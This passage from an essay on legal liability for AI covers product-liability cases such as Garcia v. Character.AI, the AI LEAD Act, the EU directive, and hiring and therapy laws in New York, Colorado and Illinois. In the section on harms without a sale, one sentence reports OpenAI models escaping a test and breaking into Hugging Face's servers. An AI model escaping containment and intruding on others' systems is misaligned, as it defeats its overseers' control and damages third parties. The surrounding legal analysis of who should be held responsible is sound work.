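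Courts had already treated aeronautical charts as products, but companies don't build other products out of charts, as they do with AI models. The judge let Garcia argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component, because it had allegedly helped integrate its models into the app. Google said the companies were entirely separate, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Goldman fears that this reasoning could make any developer strictly liable for whatever other companies build on its model.

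The usual rule is narrower. Wang and colleagues explain that a component's supplier is liable only if the component was defective, if integrating it made it defective, or if the supplier substantially took part in the integration. A developer that sells the same access to everyone would therefore have a better defence than Google had. But the rule depends on an expert being able to examine the component separately. An engineer can take the brakes out of a crashed car and test them, but once a second company has retrained a model, nobody can cleanly separate that company's changes from the original developer's work. Wang and colleagues expect this to make trials longer and more expensive.

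The Garcia case never reached a trial, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. In its ruling, the court took her allegations as true, as courts do at that stage, and decided only that she could try to prove them. Other judges can follow the ruling's reasoning about products, but they don't have to. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several such lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reports that they did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

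### Three legislative answers

A legislature can settle by statute whether software is a product. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed to do this in September 2025 with the AI LEAD Act. In a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Hawley asked why parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car but not an AI company. He was comparing AI to an older product, but the comparison is fairly good for this purpose because in both cases the maker chose the design and the child could not inspect it.

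The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers in federal court for defective design, failure to warn, broken promises about the product, and unreasonably dangerous products. Companies that deploy AI would be liable if they modified or misused it, but could seek dismissal if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The bill's definition of a developer also includes anyone who builds a system for their own use. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*.

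The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but does not have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, a court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive also covers defects that a manufacturer introduces through later updates, which suits software much better than a rule that covers only defects present at the time of sale.

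Under the directive, people can claim compensation for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data. They can't claim for discrimination alone, so the directive doesn't compensate an applicant whom a hiring program wrongly rejects. The presumption also doesn't help patients diagnosed by a faulty program if each of them can show only a one in five chance that the fault caused their harm.

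British law still treats products mainly as physical things. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025, which concerns safety rules, defines a product as a tangible item that results from a method of production. The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which governs compensation, covers goods and electricity but probably not a chatbot on a website. The chatbot's developer could therefore face strict liability in France but only a negligence claim in England. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, began reviewing the 1987 Act in 2025.

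### The Los Angeles verdict

Leicht's example of a harm that product rules miss was the effect of smartphones and social media on teenagers, for which no single app was responsible. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury considered a small part of that harm in a suit brought by a 20-year-old woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child. The jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The suit also alleged that the companies had failed to warn her of the risks, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026).

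The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with 70% of each to come from Meta and 30% from YouTube's owner, Google. Jurors blamed the companies for the plaintiff's depression and anxiety, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

The verdict disproves the strongest version of Leicht's claim. Under California law, a company's carelessness need only be a substantial factor in an injury, even if there were other causes, and jurors can divide the damages among those responsible. The makers of several apps can therefore share the blame for one person's illness. The verdict was also for negligence, so it did not depend on calling a social network a product. This supports Easterbrook's preference for general rules.

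But the jury heard about one woman, whose lawyers could show which apps she had used and what happened to her. It did not decide whether social media has made teenagers in general more depressed, which would require comparing large groups of people. An appeal court would have to decide whether Section 230 or the First Amendment protects the features she complained about. The verdict does not bind other juries and did not make either company change anything.

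It was a bellwether trial, a test case that helps lawyers estimate what similar claims are worth. LegalReader's *California Jury Finds Meta, YouTube Liable for Social Media Addiction* (2026) reports more than 1,600 plaintiffs in the consolidated cases. If each won $6 million, the total would be more than $9.6 billion, a significant sum even for Meta and Google. The plaintiffs include about 250 school districts, whose cases would test Leicht's claim better because the cost of hiring more counsellors is a single loss that combines the troubles of thousands of pupils.

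A state can also sue, and in a case like the one New Mexico brought against Meta, it can seek penalties for unlawful conduct without showing how that conduct affected each child. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta, 62.5 times what the two companies together owed in California. According to Good Morning America (2026), the state argued that Meta had broken state protection laws, harmed children's mental health and concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The two verdicts suggest that the law can address some cumulative harms, but slowly, since the Los Angeles plaintiff had grown up by the time a jury heard her case.

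### New York's law on hiring tools

A rejected job applicant has less chance of winning a lawsuit, since most applicants never learn that a program rejected them. New York City therefore regulates this use directly. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers who use automated tools to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

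The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, the women's impact ratio is 30% divided by 40%, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though that ratio would give rejected applicants good evidence for a discrimination claim.

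In early 2024, researchers from Cornell University, Consumer Reports and the research institute Data & Society had students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (about 3%). The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or can overrule a human conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test, and those that decide their tools don't meet it don't have to publish anything.

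The city has done little to check compliance. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Relying on complaints makes little sense when the people affected can't see the tool, especially if an employer illegally fails to disclose it.

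This record is better evidence against letting companies decide in private whether a rule applies to them than against regulating uses of AI, the conclusion sometimes drawn from it. The city could require every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool and, if it thinks the tool is exempt, to explain why. The city could then check a random sample of the declarations.

### Colorado's second attempt

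Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement on 14 May 2026, and the new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement drops the old law's requirements for impact assessments and risk-management programmes, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

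Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance, health care and essential government services. An employer must tell applicants that it uses such a tool and, if it rejects someone, explain the tool's role within 30 days. The rejected applicant can ask the employer to correct wrong data or have a person reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable. The law exempts calculators, spell-checkers and ordinary spreadsheets by name, which avoids the complaint that defeated the SEC's proposal on predictive technology.

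Colorado's definition is broader than the one in California's new rules, which also take effect on 1 January. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that California covers a tool only if it substantially replaces human judgement, while Colorado also covers tools that guide or assist a decision. Unlike Colorado, California also exempts many small businesses.

But Colorado's law has a large exception for general chatbots. It does not cover a system that answers questions or generates content for consumers if nobody markets or intends it for these decisions and its terms of use prohibit them. If an employer pastes 200 CVs into such a chatbot, the developer is probably not liable under the law, which holds developers liable for discrimination only when customers use their tools as intended or advertised. The employer's position is less clear because the exception requires that the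 system is not "intended by a person" for such decisions, and a court could decide that the employer is such a person. If the court decided otherwise, the employer would not even have to tell applicants about the chatbot. In either case, Colorado's older laws against discrimination still apply.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and the legislature expected enforcement to take 40% of one full-time employee's time. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law in court. LawFuel reported in June that a stay prevents enforcement until 14 days after the judge rules on a motion that xAI will file once the state's rules are final. The state was still revising the rules in October. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) said in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general had promised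 to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber wanted a binding grace period instead.

### Illinois and AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with a patient's written consent, to record and analyse sessions, but not to make treatment decisions or talk to patients in their place. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

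This use-based rule is hard to apply to general chatbots, because the law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, and people confide in chatbots that no company advertises as therapists. A regulator could probably act against characters labelled "Psychologist" and "Therapist", which Character.AI hosted, according to Garcia's lawsuit. It would have much more trouble with an ordinary chatbot that a lonely user talks to every night about depression. The ban may also deny cheap help to people who can't afford a therapist or find one nearby, so whether it is a good law depends on how well such systems work compared with no treatment.

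### Why a general model can still come under rules for uses

Wang and colleagues argue that rules built for task-specific systems fit general-purpose AI poorly, but they recommend that the law still target uses. They argue that rules for a whole model tend to be shallow, and that scores on general tests do little to predict how a model will perform once a company has adapted it. General models also raise problems of copyright, defamation and biological weapons, each with its own law and experts, and there may be several companies between the developer and the person harmed.

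A New Mexico bill illustrates the mismatch. It defined AI broadly enough to include chatbots but required disclosure of the factors in the data behind each output. A bank that bases a credit score on 20 facts about a customer could comply by disclosing those facts. It is hard to see what a language model's developer would disclose, because the model learned from an enormous amount of text and nobody chose its factors.

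The two positions are consistent because the objection concerns what officials inspect. A rule for the model has to cover poems, computer code and CVs at once, while a rule for hiring can apply to the employer, whatever software it uses. An auditor could run 1,000 old CVs through the chatbot with the employer's own instructions, run them again with only the names changed, and compare the rankings, without examining the chatbot's other uses.

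Colorado's exception and much of the EU's high-risk list depend instead on the purpose a company states for its system, which for a chatbot often differs from its actual use. A rule based on actual use also has a drawback, because it puts the work on employers who can't examine the model. Wang and her co-authors oppose excusing developers, who are few and keep control of the core system. A sensible compromise would be to require developers to help with tests in important fields, even if their terms of use prohibit using the system in those fields.

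They would also allow some rules based on a model's technical properties, but only as a last resort against a severe and plausible harm that comes from the technology itself and that a technology-neutral rule can't practically prevent. The rule's benefits should also exceed its costs. They think catastrophic misuse could qualify, so their position is closer to that of frontier-law supporters than their criticism of compute thresholds suggests.

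### Harms without a victim, a sale or a single cause

Rules for particular uses of AI can address harms that no individual victim can prove. In the example of the hiring tool, 100 fewer women than men passed the screening. The rejected women may all be unable to show that they would have passed an unbiased screening, but an auditor can see the gap and ask the employer to justify it. A regulator can use the gap to decide what to investigate, though it doesn't prove discrimination, since the two groups may have had different qualifications.

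Such rules are weaker against harms that don't come from a listed use. Wang and colleagues suggest following what they call the risk chain, the steps between an intention and the harm. To make a biological weapon, a person needs knowledge, materials, a laboratory, and time to grow and test the organism. AI may make the knowledge easier to get without supplying the materials. A rule requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen orders would then still work, regardless of which model the customer used or how much compute went into it. It would work less well if AI could find a route that uses unregulated materials, so regulators would have to keep checking which barriers remain.

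Liability law handles models that never reach the market better than most product rules do, because negligence claims do not require a sale. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face gained at least a possible claim for its losses, whether or not anyone had put the models into service. The AI LEAD Act might also cover such a case, because its definition of a developer includes companies that build systems for their own use. But a lawsuit requires an injury. If a company's unreleased model behaves dangerously inside its own offices and harms nobody outside, no one can sue over it, and a law on AI in hiring or therapy would not apply either.

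When more than one party causes a harm, how much the injured person recovers can depend on how the law divides liability. Colorado's old law made developers and employers jointly liable, and the new one divides the loss according to fault. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 60% at fault, but the developer is bankrupt. Under joint liability, the applicant could collect the full $100,000 from the employer. If each defendant owes only its share, the applicant gets only the employer's $40,000.

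### Adapting without a forecast

Dickinson would reply that a general duty can cover a technology nobody foresaw. New York passed its hiring law in 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, and wrote it for tools that produce a score, a classification or a recommendation. American employment discrimination law is much older, and since 1971 courts have applied it to hiring tests that look neutral but exclude one group without a good business reason. That law applies to a chatbot without amendment. The jurors in Los Angeles likewise judged the design of social networks under negligence law, which is older than computers.

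The threat of liability can also change a product before any judgment. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Politicians and regulators were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits were only part of the reason. No legislator had to predict in 2022 that teenagers would become attached to fictional characters. The disadvantage of learning this way was delay, since the company acted more than a year and a half after Sewell Setzer died.

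Liability law still requires a forecast, but leaves it to the company. In a negligence case, liability depends partly on which dangers the company should have foreseen. The EU directive generally excuses a manufacturer if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states may withdraw that defence. A chatbot company is well placed to foresee what will happen to its users because it can study their conversations. The developer of a general model will find it much harder to foresee every use, and Wang and colleagues note that courts have generally been reluctant to hold the makers of general-purpose technologies liable for what others do with them. A telephone maker, for example, is not held liable for crimes that people plan over the phone.
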